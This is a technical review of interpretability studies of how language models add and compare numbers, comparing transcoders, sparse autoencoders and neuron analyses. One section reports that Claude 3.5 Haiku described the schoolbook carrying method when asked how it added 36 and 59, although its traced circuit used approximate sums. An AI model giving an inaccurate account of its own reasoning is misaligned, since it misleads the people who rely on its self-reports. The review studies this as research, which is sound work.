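The prompts behind these scores probably include very few sums. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the correct next token was rare in ordinary text and the model gave it a probability below about 82%. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits, which are common tokens, so most answers to sums would be too common to qualify. Ameisen and colleagues likewise chose tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 18-layer model gets 98.6% of two-digit additions right, and its confidence in many of its answers is probably too high for them to qualify.

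Averages over general text also depend mostly on features unrelated to numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found that 2,931 of the 10 million features for the 18-layer model, about 0.03%, were prominent on two-digit addition. A dictionary could reconstruct ordinary text well but represent addition badly, or the reverse.

Reconstruction quality varies with the type of text. SAEs for Gemma 2 caused the smallest increase in loss on a collection of formulaic mathematics questions, which suggests that arithmetic may be easier to reconstruct than average text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a much harder case, a request disguised with scrambled capital letters, where almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

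A graph may have a high replacement score on a sum and still show little of the calculation. Suppose features that promote any number contribute 8 units to the logit of "95", and an error node contributes 2. If the paths through the features lead back to the tokens without further errors, the replacement score is 0.8. But if the features promote "94" just as strongly, the model's preference for "95" over "94" comes only from the error node. A more useful graph would start from the difference between the logits of "95" and a wrong answer such as "94". The features' equal contributions then cancel, and the score falls to 0.

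Path length also has to be interpreted differently for arithmetic. For the Copenhagen prompt, a shorter path mostly means fewer copies. For the ones digit of a sum, the parallelogram constraint means that a path through a general sum feature has at least three edges: from the operands to a lookup-table feature, from there to the sum feature, and from the sum feature to the output. The average path length can be below three without indicating a problem, because features for the approximate size of the operands can affect the output directly. But if every path for the ones digit has only two edges, the graph contains no general sum feature for that digit.

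Labels based on general text can also be wrong for number features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, because they had seen it only on ordinary text. Testing it on every two-digit addition showed that it was a lookup-table feature for "6 and 9". The wrong label could score well on an automated test that uses similar text, and it would make the lookup indistinguishable from its result.

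Some of the material for a direct comparison on numbers already exists. Ameisen and colleagues published CLT and PLT graphs of the 18-layer model for "5 + 3 =" and for the sequence "7 14 21 28 35". SAEs, skip transcoders and CLTs are all available for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, so researchers could compare the three on the same sums if models this small can add reliably.

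## Two-digit addition seen through cross-layer features

The most detailed arithmetic circuit known from a CLT is for a single prompt, "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a 30-million-feature CLT, then examined how the same features behave on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The circuit includes intermediate steps that a collapsed CLT would leave out, including a general feature for sums ending in 5. Checking whether the CLT omitted other steps would require a matching PLT or SAE, but Ameisen and colleagues describe PLTs only for their 18-layer research model.

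The prompts include the prefix "calc:" because the 18-layer model adds much better with it, though Haiku doesn't need it. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in both models but present Haiku's circuit because its patterns are clearer. Haiku answered all of these addition prompts correctly, and the 18-layer model answered 98.6% correctly. They suggest that the 18-layer model may make mistakes because its features are less precise. One could test this by checking whether the mistakes occur on problems where those features are least precise.

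### Operand plots

To find out what a feature does, Ameisen and colleagues drew an *operand plot*, a 100-by-100 grid with one cell for each problem. A cell's position gives the two operands, and its colour gives the feature's activation on the "=" token. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier plotted neurons in the same way. An operand plot covers every possible input, so it is a complete description of the feature on two-digit addition, whereas researchers have to guess the meaning of most features from a sample of texts.

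The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to. A feature that depends on only one operand gives horizontal or vertical stripes. A feature that is active only when each operand has a particular last digit gives a grid of points ten cells apart in both directions. All problems with the same sum lie on one diagonal, so a feature that responds to a property of the sum gives diagonal lines.

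The embedding weight plot shows the direct effect of each number token on a feature's encoder, and the output weight plot shows the feature's direct effect on the logit of each number from 0 to 99. In their analysis, Ameisen and colleagues looked at outputs up to 999, because a feature that promotes 95, 195, 295 and so on looks like a feature for 95 alone if the plot stops at 99. The model represents each of these numbers as a single token, so it has to produce "95" in one prediction and cannot write the sum digit by digit.

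### Add, lookup-table and sum features

The features at the "=" token fall into three main types. In their labels, an underscore stands for any digits and a tilde means "approximately". The last column gives the number of problems on which each example feature would fire if its label described it exactly.

| Type | Responds to | Operand plot | Example | Problems out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
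| Add | one operand | stripes | "add _9" | 1,000 for one operand, 1,900 if either can end in 9 |
| Lookup-table | a condition on each operand | grid of points, or a blurred patch | "_6 + _9" | 100 in one order, 200 in both |
| Sum, last digit | the result | ten-spaced diagonals | "sum = _5" | 1,000 |
| Sum, last two digits | the result | two diagonals (95 and 195) | "sum = _95" | 100 |

Some features fit none of these types. A few are active on most of the 10,000 problems. Others have mixed patterns that are hard to describe, but they have less influence on the answer.

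Features of the same type also differ in precision. Some respond to an exact digit or number, some to an exact range, such as ten consecutive numbers, and some to a blurred range 2 to 50 numbers wide. Many respond to a number's remainder after division by 10 or 100, and fewer to its remainder after division by 2, 5, 25 or 50. Ameisen and colleagues also found features for written patterns, such as numbers that start with 51, though these had little influence on sums.

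Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar grids outside Claude, in three open-source transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, where the features that mattered for addition were mostly near-copies of single neurons. Removing the contributions of these features cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A second group of features matched the neurons less closely and had weaker effects, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider it an artefact of training. Some of the important features in Haiku have operand plots similar to those of neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described in concurrent work. Ameisen and colleagues add that a CLT may not split up the calculation in the simplest way, and that some of the less important features may be artefacts of the model's periodic representation of numbers.

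### From 36 and 59 to 95

The circuit begins with features on the two operand tokens. On "36", separate features represent the last digit ("_6"), the number itself ("36") and its rough size ("~30"). On "59", the corresponding features are "_9", "59" and "~59". Some of these features are broader than their labels. For example, one that fires on numbers ending in 6 also fires on "six" and "June". Attention carries the information to the "=" token, where most of the calculation takes place along three paths.

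| Path | Add feature | Lookup-table feature | Sum feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones digit | "add _9" | "_6 + _9" | "sum = _5" |
| Medium precision | "add ~57" | "~36 + ~60" | "sum ~92" |
| Low precision | none in the simplified diagram | "~40 + ~50" | "sum ~92" |

The results then combine. "Sum = _5" and "sum ~92" together support "sum = _95", and all of these features support the output "95".

The model needs the medium-precision path to determine the tens digit. If its features specified only that one operand is in the 30s and the other in the 50s, the sum could be anything from 80 to 98, and both 85 and 95 end in 5. If they specified each operand to within 2, the sum would be between 91 and 99, and 95 would be the only possibility. An approximate sum therefore determines the tens digit as long as its range contains only one number with the right last digit, so the model doesn't need a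 separate feature for carrying a 1.

The paths also contain the lookup step that the parallelogram constraint requires, and an additional step before it. A path can run from the token "59" to "_9", "add _9", "_6 + _9", "sum = _5", "sum = _95" and the output. This path has six edges, twice the minimum for a path through a general sum feature.

The additional step may be necessary. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), describes the "_6 + _9" feature as responding to the digits in either order. A feature only one step away from the operands could not do this without also firing on 6+6 or 9+9, but a feature with an earlier step before it could. Suppose each 9 adds 1 to the feature's input, each 6 adds 0.6, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature then fires on 6+9 and 9+6, which both give 1.6, but not on 6+6, which gives 1.2. It would also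 fire on 9+9, which gives 2, unless an earlier "_9 + _9" feature suppressed it. Other mechanisms are possible, and attention could also play a part if its pattern changes between problems.

However, six edges is the length of one path, not the average path length in the graph. Many features also affect the output directly. Each node in the simplified diagram can stand for several features grouped by hand. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the answer such diagrams explain, because the researchers deliberately left out uninteresting but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

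### Connections across all sums

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the weights that connect addition features on every prompt. For two CLT features at the same token, this global weight is the edge weight without the source's activation and without attention:

$$V_{s\to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Big)^{\!\top} W_{\text{enc},t}$$

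It can therefore describe how features at "=" affect one another but not how the operands reach "=".

To reduce interference in Haiku's weights, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. For the 18-layer model, they published a tool for exploring the weights among its 2,931 addition features. These features form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with 50 trillion for the whole dictionary of 10 million. They could interpret most connections in this smaller set from the operand plots of the two features each connection joins.

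The features from 36+59 turned out to belong to a larger network in Haiku:

| Feature | Further connections |
|---|---|
| "add _9" | promotes other lookup-table features, such as "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9" |
| "_6 + _9" | promotes "sum = _15", "sum = _25" and other sums ending in 5 |
| "sum = _5" | receives input from other lookup-table features, such as "_8 + _7" and "_4 + _1" |
| "~36 + ~60" | also receives input from "add ~62" |

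The third row is the most direct evidence on whether the CLT skips steps. It shows "_6 + _9" and "_8 + _7" meeting in "sum = _5", whereas a collapsed circuit would have no node where they meet. At least for the ones digit, this CLT did not completely replace the second step, even though its sparsity penalty favors doing so.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature for "_6 + _9" also promotes answers ending in 5 directly, without going through a sum feature. This direct connection is accurate if the model's own lookup neurons promote these answers as soon as they fire. Alternatively, later layers may promote them after reading "ends in 5", with the CLT assigning their output to the earlier feature. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) could help distinguish these cases, because its "_6 + _9" feature can only write to its own layer. If the PLT feature's direct effect on the answer were much weaker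 than the CLT feature's, most of the CLT feature's direct effect would come from later layers.

Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the circuit as a "graph of heuristics", in which rough rules about the operands feed into rules about the sum. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that neurons in language models act as a collection of such rules. Ameisen and colleagues extend this finding by using the CLT to describe how the rules depend on one another.

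### Suppressing features in the model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They first recorded the output of every MLP layer on the prompt. In a second run, they used the recorded outputs up to a chosen layer and added a multiple of the selected features' outputs to them. The later layers ran as usual, with the attention patterns held fixed throughout.

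They set each group of features to the negative of its original value (the label on their plot gives a factor of −2). This is a stronger intervention than switching the features off, because the negated features write the opposite of their normal output.

Suppressing "_6" weakened the whole ones-digit path, including "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95". The magnitude path, including "sum ~92", stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with confidence. Suppressing the rough-size features "~30" or "~59" weakened the magnitude path but not the ones-digit path. The two paths are therefore largely separate in the model as well as in the graph.

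If the model added the remaining 9 to itself, that would explain the answer 98, since 9+9 ends in 8. The same explanation fails for the other case, where suppressing "_9" gave 91, because 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. The more reliable result is that in both cases the last digit changed while the answer stayed in the nineties.

The answer 98 also shows that the label "sum ~92" is only rough. If the model's estimate of the sum were centred on 92, 88 would be a better answer than 98, because it also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. Together, the magnitude features must favour numbers nearer to the true sum of 95.

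Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. This is consistent with separate paths for the approximate sum and the last digit. Without the last digit, the model can still estimate the sum to within a few units, and a range of five contains at most one number with any given ending. Suppressing "sum = _95" gave a wider spread, which, according to the paper, may come from the "sum ~92" features. The ones-digit path should still have favoured numbers ending in 5. However, giving the "sum = _95" feature a negative value pushes against 95 itself, which makes the result harder to interpret than simply removing the feature would.

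Some of these effects were almost bound to occur. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from their weights, so suppressing "_6" has to reduce the input to "_6 + _9". Ameisen and colleagues point out that the effects further downstream are the real test. The drop in "sum = _95" and the change in the answer are better evidence because they can depend on how Haiku's own later layers respond.

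Ameisen and colleagues show the predicted answers after suppressing "_6", "_9", "_6 + _9" and "sum = _95", all on one prompt. An important further experiment would be to suppress "sum = _5" alone on many problems. If different pairs of digits whose sums end in 5 all act through this feature, suppressing it should make the last digit uncertain for 36+59, 38+57 and 34+51, but not for 36+58.

### Mistakes in labelling features

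Ameisen and colleagues made several mistakes when they labelled these features from text examples alone. They confused "_6 + _9" with "sum = _5", which is understandable because both fire just before numbers that end in 5, so their examples look alike. To distinguish them, one has to know where each feature does not fire. For instance, "_6 + _9" does not fire on 38+57, whose sum also ends in 5, but a list of a feature's strongest examples contains no such cases.

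They also had trouble telling apart approximate features of different widths, because a feature for numbers within 5 of 60 can share many of its strongest examples with one for numbers within 20 of 60. Some features also seemed to respond to only a few particular inputs because those inputs were common in the dataset. This could happen with years, since numbers that begin with 19 or 20 are much more common in text than their neighbours.

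These errors would matter for a comparison of dictionaries. Labelling a lookup-table feature as a sum feature makes an intact circuit look as though it skipped a step, and mistaking a general feature for a narrow one makes the circuit look more like memorisation than it is. A fair comparison would use operand plots for all three dictionaries, which requires only one run of the model per problem.

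### The same features outside explicit sums

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature also fires on many texts that are not arithmetic problems. In each of the following examples, there was a reason for the next number to end in 5 or to begin with a number ending in 5.

- In a table of astronomical measurements, a measurement period starts at minute 6. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one ends at minute 45.
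- In a table of business costs, each cost is about $9,000 higher than the last. After $26,880, the next cost is $35,820, and 26 plus 9 gives 35.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next item is the year of publication. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the full graph for the citation. It contained five features they recognised from ordinary sums and two groups of features about the journal. One group represented journals founded around 1960, and the other represented journals founded in years ending in 0. The model thus seems to split the founding year into an approximate value and a last digit, as it does with 36 and 59.

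They then replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the right last digit for 9+9. Suppressing "_6 + _9" had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through the sum and output features was strong enough to change the prediction. A completely collapsed feature would instead have a strong direct effect, with no sum features in between. The citation is therefore some of the best evidence that this CLT preserves the step from lookup to sum, though it is a single example.

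The features also take part in longer calculations. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, so it has to use 9 without outputting it. In the graph, the features for 4+5 both promote the answer "9" directly and help activate later features that use 9 in the multiplication. Features that detect the type of expression steer the model towards the multiplication.

The direct push towards "9" arises because a transcoder feature with a given activation always writes the same vectors, whether or not more steps follow. If those vectors promote "9", other features have to outweigh them when the answer is 27. The model itself may promote "9" only after detecting that the calculation is finished. In that case, the CLT would show an early push that the model doesn't have, and later features would have to cancel it. A PLT graph of the same prompt would help check this.

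These examples don't show how the model recognises that it should add. The model has to identify the journal *Polymer*, recall when it began and select the volume number before it can add. Lindsey and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### How Haiku describes its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it got 95. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1. The graph for the answer "95" in this conversation had the same add, lookup-table and sum features as the graph for the shorter prompt, with no sign of the carrying procedure.

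The description is partly correct, since the circuit does look up 6+9, but it is wrong about the tens digit, which comes from approximate sums. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately during training.

The absence of a carrying step in the graph is weaker evidence than the presence of the approximate path, because pruning or the CLT's reconstruction errors could have hidden a carry signal. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successful cases. The suppression experiments confirm that the approximate path affects the answer, but they do not rule out another mechanism working alongside it.

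### Applying the four tests of simplification

Testing whether the CLT needs fewer nodes than a PLT at the same replacement score on 36+59 would require a PLT for Haiku. The simplified diagram cannot be used for this comparison, because researchers chose its nodes and grouped them by hand.

The published pairs of CLT and PLT graphs for the 18-layer model cover "5 + 3 =" and the sequence "7 14 21 28 35", which are easier prompts than 36+59 and would test different things. The answer to 5+3 has a single digit, so the model need not combine a last digit with an approximate size, and a short path could be accurate. In the sequence, the model may take several steps to find the difference of 7 and add it to 35, or it may remember the multiples of 7. A pair of graphs for a sum such as 36+59 would be a better test of skipped steps.

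A dictionary that collapsed every sum into one step would need 10,000 features. The 18-layer model's CLT has 2,931 prominent addition features, which suggests that it does not simply store each answer. But if Ameisen and colleagues used the same cut-off for this model as for Haiku, the count leaves out any feature that fires on fewer than 10 problems, including any that memorises a single sum. To find out whether merging layers raised or lowered the number of features, one would also need the corresponding count for this model's existing PLTs.

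The CLT does well on intermediate steps, as far as one can check. Its "sum = _5" feature receives input from several pairs of digits, and the experiments on 36+59 and the journal citation show that changes to earlier features affect the answer through later ones. But a CLT cannot reveal a step for which it has no feature. SAEs on the residual stream might find a property, such as a carry, that is present in the model but missing from the CLT. They would also show in which layer "ends in 5" first appears, which one could compare with the layer where the CLT's sum feature fires.

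It is still unclear how much complexity has moved into the decoders. Some of Haiku's features write mainly to one or a few layers, and others write all the way to the last. Anyone with the CLT's weights could measure which layers the addition features write to, and whether "_6 + _9" writes the same vector to each of them or switches from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5". The global weights do not show this because they add up the decoders for all the layers in between. This measurement needs no other dictionary, but judging whether the extra decoders are worthwhile would require a comparison with PLTs that have the same total number of parameters.

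## Other number tasks: greater-than, carrying and per-layer circuits

Four studies cover the same number task in GPT-2 small, using neurons, a PLT, a CLT and an unusual kind of SAE. The model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any number above 11 gives a possible date. The studies differ in how they selected units and in the tests they used, so they allow only a rough comparison of architectures.

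### Neurons that add up to greater-than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built the task from a template with 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and start years ending in 02 to 98. GPT-2 splits most years before 1900 into two tokens, so it can predict the last two digits in one step. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of the answer $y$, the two measures of success are

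$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > \text{YY}} p_y - \sum_{y \le \text{YY}} p_y, \qquad \text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{\text{YY}+1} - p_{\text{YY}-1}$$

GPT-2 scored 81.7% on the first measure, probability difference, and 6.0% on the second over 10,000 sentences. The second measure is useful because a model that always answered 99 would have a perfect probability difference without reading the start year.

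To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used *path patching*. They ran the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, then fed values from that run into the original run, one path at a time. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 then raises the probability of years after 01 instead, and the probability difference falls if the path matters.

In the resulting circuit, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 (the model's layers are numbered 0 to 11) bring the start year to the last token, where MLPs 8 to 11 make later years more likely. When the rest of the model received the 01 sentence, this circuit kept 89.5% of the original probability difference. When only the circuit received the 01 sentence, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

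The four MLPs have different roles. Patching MLP 8's direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, patching the direct path lowered performance by 56%, and patching the indirect paths lowered it by 16%. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8's own output shows no greater-than pattern. Hanna and colleagues concluded that MLPs 9 to 11 compute greater-than together and in steps.

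Most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons had almost no effect when patched, and none of the important ones computes greater-than alone. The reason applies to dictionary features too. The direct effect of a neuron or feature on the logit of year $y$, when the start year is $x$, is

$$H(x, y) = a(x)\,w(y)$$

where $a$ is the activation and $w$ a fixed pattern over the output years. The start year can only scale this pattern. A unit with positive activations that raises "30" when the start year is 20 therefore cannot lower "30" when the start year is 40. Several units have to share the task, and the ten most important neurons together gave a rough version of greater-than.

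The circuit is also active in some sentences where it gives wrong answers. For "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same components and still predicts a later year. GPT-2 also fails on "17YY is smaller than 17", although the circuit could solve it. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers, and note that the MLPs could contain a lookup table that maps each start year to later years.

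### Per-layer features against neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues traced one of these prompts with their PLTs for GPT-2. The most important features were in layer 10 and received the start year through head 1 of layer 9, which agrees with the neuron study. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and examined the layer 10 features whose activations varied most.

The strongest inputs to these features through that attention head came from layer 0 features for two-digit numbers. Both the fixed weights and the edges on particular prompts showed this, even though only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers and interference can distort fixed weights. The layer 10 features that varied most fire for certain ranges of start years and raise the model's predictions for the years that follow.

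Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether PLT features describe MLP 10 more sparsely than neurons do. They ranked both by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts, kept the top $k$, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference for every $k$ from 1 to 100. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

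However, the PLT's performance dropped sharply at the 24th feature. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this may be because that feature raises the logits of all the years about equally. An exactly equal increase would not change the relative odds of valid and invalid years, so the drop more likely comes from small differences in the increase or from side effects on layer 11 and the final normalisation. Even the complete PLT did not match GPT-2's own performance.

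Ranking by variance may also have understated how well the neurons perform, because a neuron's activation can vary a great deal between prompts without affecting the answer. Hanna and colleagues had instead ranked neurons by the effect of patching them. The curves show that a few PLT features can replace much of MLP 10, but the gap between features and neurons could be smaller if the comparison used the neurons that most affect the answer.

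### A cross-layer transcoder on the same sentence

The AI company Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small to see whether it would recover this known mechanism. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the CLT, which uses ReLU and has 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. Its L0 is 79, probably summed over all layers, because Goodfire calls the figure consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, who sum L0 over layers. Its token accuracy is 59%, presumably the share of tokens for which the replacement model and GPT-2 make the same top prediction.

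Goodfire built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely answers, it took the 16 features with the strongest edges. It then ran about 100 prompts with other start years and plotted how each feature affected every possible answer, adding up the feature's decoder vectors over all later layers. It describes nine hand-picked features:

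| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on the predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all | raises years after 12, most strongly after 60 |
| 407684 | nearly all | raises years after about 15, lowers earlier ones |
| 451291 | many, with gaps | mostly raises years after 39 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | raises years from 10 to about 30, lowers later ones |
| 349410 | 11 only | raises years around 11 |
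| 402486 | below 27 | raises low years, lowers high ones |
| 399423 | odd years | raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 456115 | not specified | raises multiples of 5, lowers their neighbours |
| 475549 | mostly years ending in 1 | raises years ending in 2 |

The first two features hardly depend on the start year. Promoting large numbers is better than guessing and can raise the probability difference considerably, but it is not a comparison with the start year. Feature 425104 promotes "62" even after a start year of 90. Features 461858 and 349410 depend strongly on the start year and look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons do.

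The plots do not always match the texts that activate the features most strongly. In ordinary text, feature 425104 responds to the later dates in dense chronologies, including one in Roman numerals, so it seems to depend on context after all. Feature 349410 fires before many numbers under 30, not just after an 11. Goodfire suggests that the plots miss interactions between features. It also notes that this kind of analysis was designed for components that write one vector, whereas a CLT feature writes several.

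The parity feature, 399423, was the sixth most influential of 146 features for the answer "20". The words that activate it most strongly in ordinary text include "and" in "pros and cons" and "or" in "right or wrong", so Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. The feature does not help to choose a later year, and Lindsey and colleagues call it a seemingly inappropriate heuristic for the task.

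It need not be an error of the CLT, though. An attribution graph explains why GPT-2 assigned each year its probability, and "greater than" is only one property of those probabilities. If GPT-2 favours even years after odd ones, a faithful graph should contain such a feature. One could check whether GPT-2 has this preference from its outputs alone.

### Why the features cover such narrow ranges

Sparsity alone can favour narrow features. Suppose a dictionary has to write 1 for every year $y$ later than the start year $x$, and 0 for the others, with both between 0 and 99. Let a square bracket be 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. There are two exact ways to do this with 100 features:

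$$[y > x] = \sum_{t=0}^{99} [x = t]\,[y > t] \qquad \text{or} \qquad [y > x] = 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{99} [x \ge t]\,[y = t]$$

On the left, each feature fires for one start year and raises the output for all later years. On the right, each feature fires for every start year from $t$ onwards and lowers the output for year $t$, while a constant bias supplies the 1. The first method has one active feature per prompt, and the second has 50.5 on average. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the narrow features, even if the model uses broad ones.

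Lindsey and colleagues also attribute the narrowness to how sparse transcoders are trained. This argument applies equally to PLTs and CLTs, and a PLT for Gemma 3 4B provides some evidence for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features in this PLT that matched a single neuron typically fired only about a third as often as the neuron did. Narrow features in a CLT therefore do not by themselves show that it has merged several layers.

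Part of the difference from the neuron study may come from how Goodfire chose its features. Goodfire selected them on a single prompt, and notes that combining scores from many prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. A search based on 1711 will find any feature that fires only for 11, whereas a search over all start years would rank such a feature low. Hanna and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues selected units over many start years, which favours broad ones. Goodfire expects that other start years have narrow features of their own. Making graphs for all 100 prompts and counting how many start years each selected feature covers would show whether this is right.

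### Whether this CLT skips a step

Goodfire gives the layer of only one feature, 425104, which reads in layer 8. If features are numbered consecutively through the layers, which fits this case, all nine read in layers 7, 8 or 9. That would put them later than the first layers, where the GPT-2 CLT of Lange and colleagues had most of its active features on ordinary text.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge MLP layers only after attention has brought the necessary information to the token. In the greater-than circuit, the heads that bring the start year to the last token are in layers 5 to 9, so no feature at that token can depend on the start year through this circuit before layer 5. The same limit applies to the "=" token in a sum.

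Within that limit, the CLT may still have attributed some computation to earlier layers than the ones that perform it. MLP 10 has the largest direct effect on the answer, but by this numbering none of the nine features reads in layer 10, so the CLT may assign MLP 10's output to features that read in layer 8 or 9. That would be accurate if the MLPs worked in parallel from the same start-year signal, but patching showed that MLP 8 acts mainly through later MLPs, so at least part of the calculation is sequential.

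Goodfire's plots cannot settle this because they sum the decoders for all layers. Plotting each decoder separately would show where the pattern comes from. MLP 8 alone does not produce greater-than, so if a feature that reads in layer 8 appears to do so, most of the pattern should come from its decoders for layers 9 to 11. Patching MLP 8's output would then test whether the later MLPs still write what the CLT predicts. Nine features chosen for their clear interpretations are also too few to represent the whole graph.

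The greater-than task is a weaker test of skipped steps than addition, because a circuit with few steps is plausible here. The model reads only one number, so the parallelogram constraint does not apply, and one layer of features could in principle do everything after attention has brought in the start year.

### An SAE that finds attention heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used an SAE to find which attention heads take part in the greater-than task. They trained it on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads for ten sentences, five normal and five with no sensible answer, such as one about a war that lasted "from 2024 to 19". The SAE had 200 features, fewer than the 768 entries of the vectors it rebuilt, so it compressed its input.

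For each head and sentence, they kept only the index of the most active feature. A head whose top feature often differs between normal and impossible sentences probably takes part in the task. This method selected 29 heads, compared with 9 in the circuit of Hanna and colleagues. When the other heads received the 01 sentence, the 29 heads gave a probability difference of 76.5%. On the same 100 sentences, the smaller circuit gave 71.3% and the unmodified model gave 77.0%.

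The 29 heads include several in layers 10 and 11 whose role Hanna and colleagues attribute to MLPs. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that looking only at attention may have made these heads seem more important than they are. When they plotted the SAE's activations, sentences separated much more clearly by century than by the last two digits, even though those digits determine the answer. The method takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small, but it finds components and does not explain the comparison that the MLPs carry out.

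| Study | Units | How the units were chosen | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | attention heads, MLPs and neurons | effect of patching over many prompts | circuit keeps 89.5% of the probability difference; ten neurons roughly compute greater-than |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | PLT features in layer 10 | variance over 100 prompts | better than the same number of neurons below 24 units |
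| Goodfire | CLT features at the last token | strongest edges on one prompt | mixture of narrow, general and parity features |
| O'Neill and Bui | attention heads, found with an SAE | features specific to normal sentences | 29 heads nearly match the full model, with the MLPs left in place |

None of the four includes a replacement score, completeness score or path length for this task, so it is unclear which architecture produces the smallest or most complete graph. PLT and CLT features both divide the start years into ranges. A matched test would take fairly little compute, since GPT-2 is small and Lange and colleagues have already trained a CLT and PLTs for it with the same number of features.

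### Looking for the carry with SAE features

The best evidence on SAEs for addition itself comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can find a given variable inside a model. One of these variables is the carry in two-digit addition. The researchers used prompts such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on examples that the models answered correctly.

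The test swaps the carry between two sums. The ones digits of 17+25 produce a carry, and those of 30+47 do not. If a set of features represents the carry, copying their values from 30+47 into the run on 17+25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up the residual stream. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) is a supervised method that trains new directions to make the swaps work. The other methods start from existing units and learn only which ones to swap. These units were publicly available SAE features, principal components, or individual coordinates of the residual stream. The benchmark calls the coordinates neurons, but they are different from the MLP neurons discussed so far.

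| Units swapped | Gemma 2 2B: average over layers (best layer) | Llama 3.1 8B: average over layers (best layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions (DAS) | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Individual coordinates | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| SAE features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| Entire vector | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |

SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates, and in Llama they did worse on average. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as faint signs of success. They think the difference probably arises because Llama, unlike Gemma, stores a multi-digit number as one token.

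The scores are even weaker than they look, because some swaps succeed without isolating a carry. Half of the test uses random pairs of sums. In about half of those pairs, the carry is the same in both sums, so the answer should not change, and an intervention with no effect would therefore score about 25% overall. The other half uses pairs such as 17+75 and 11+71, where removing the carry should change 92 to 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11+71, so copying the whole answer would count as a success. If the other pairs are similar, copying would score nearly 50% overall without any representation of a carry, which is consistent with the 45% for the entire vector in Llama's best layer.

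The low SAE score is little evidence about SAEs in particular, because even directions trained for this purpose reached only 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable. This would fit the circuit for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where an approximate sum determines the tens digit. SAE features are easier to judge on multiple-choice science questions, where the models clearly represent the position of the correct answer. In Llama's best layer, they reached 67%, compared with 82% for coordinates and 84% for DAS.

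Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the carry could have a nonlinear representation, which none of their methods would find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions were substantially better at locating variables in a follow-up competition. Any claim that such a method has found a carry needs additional checks, because a very flexible function might make the swaps work by rearranging information that the model does not use as a carry.

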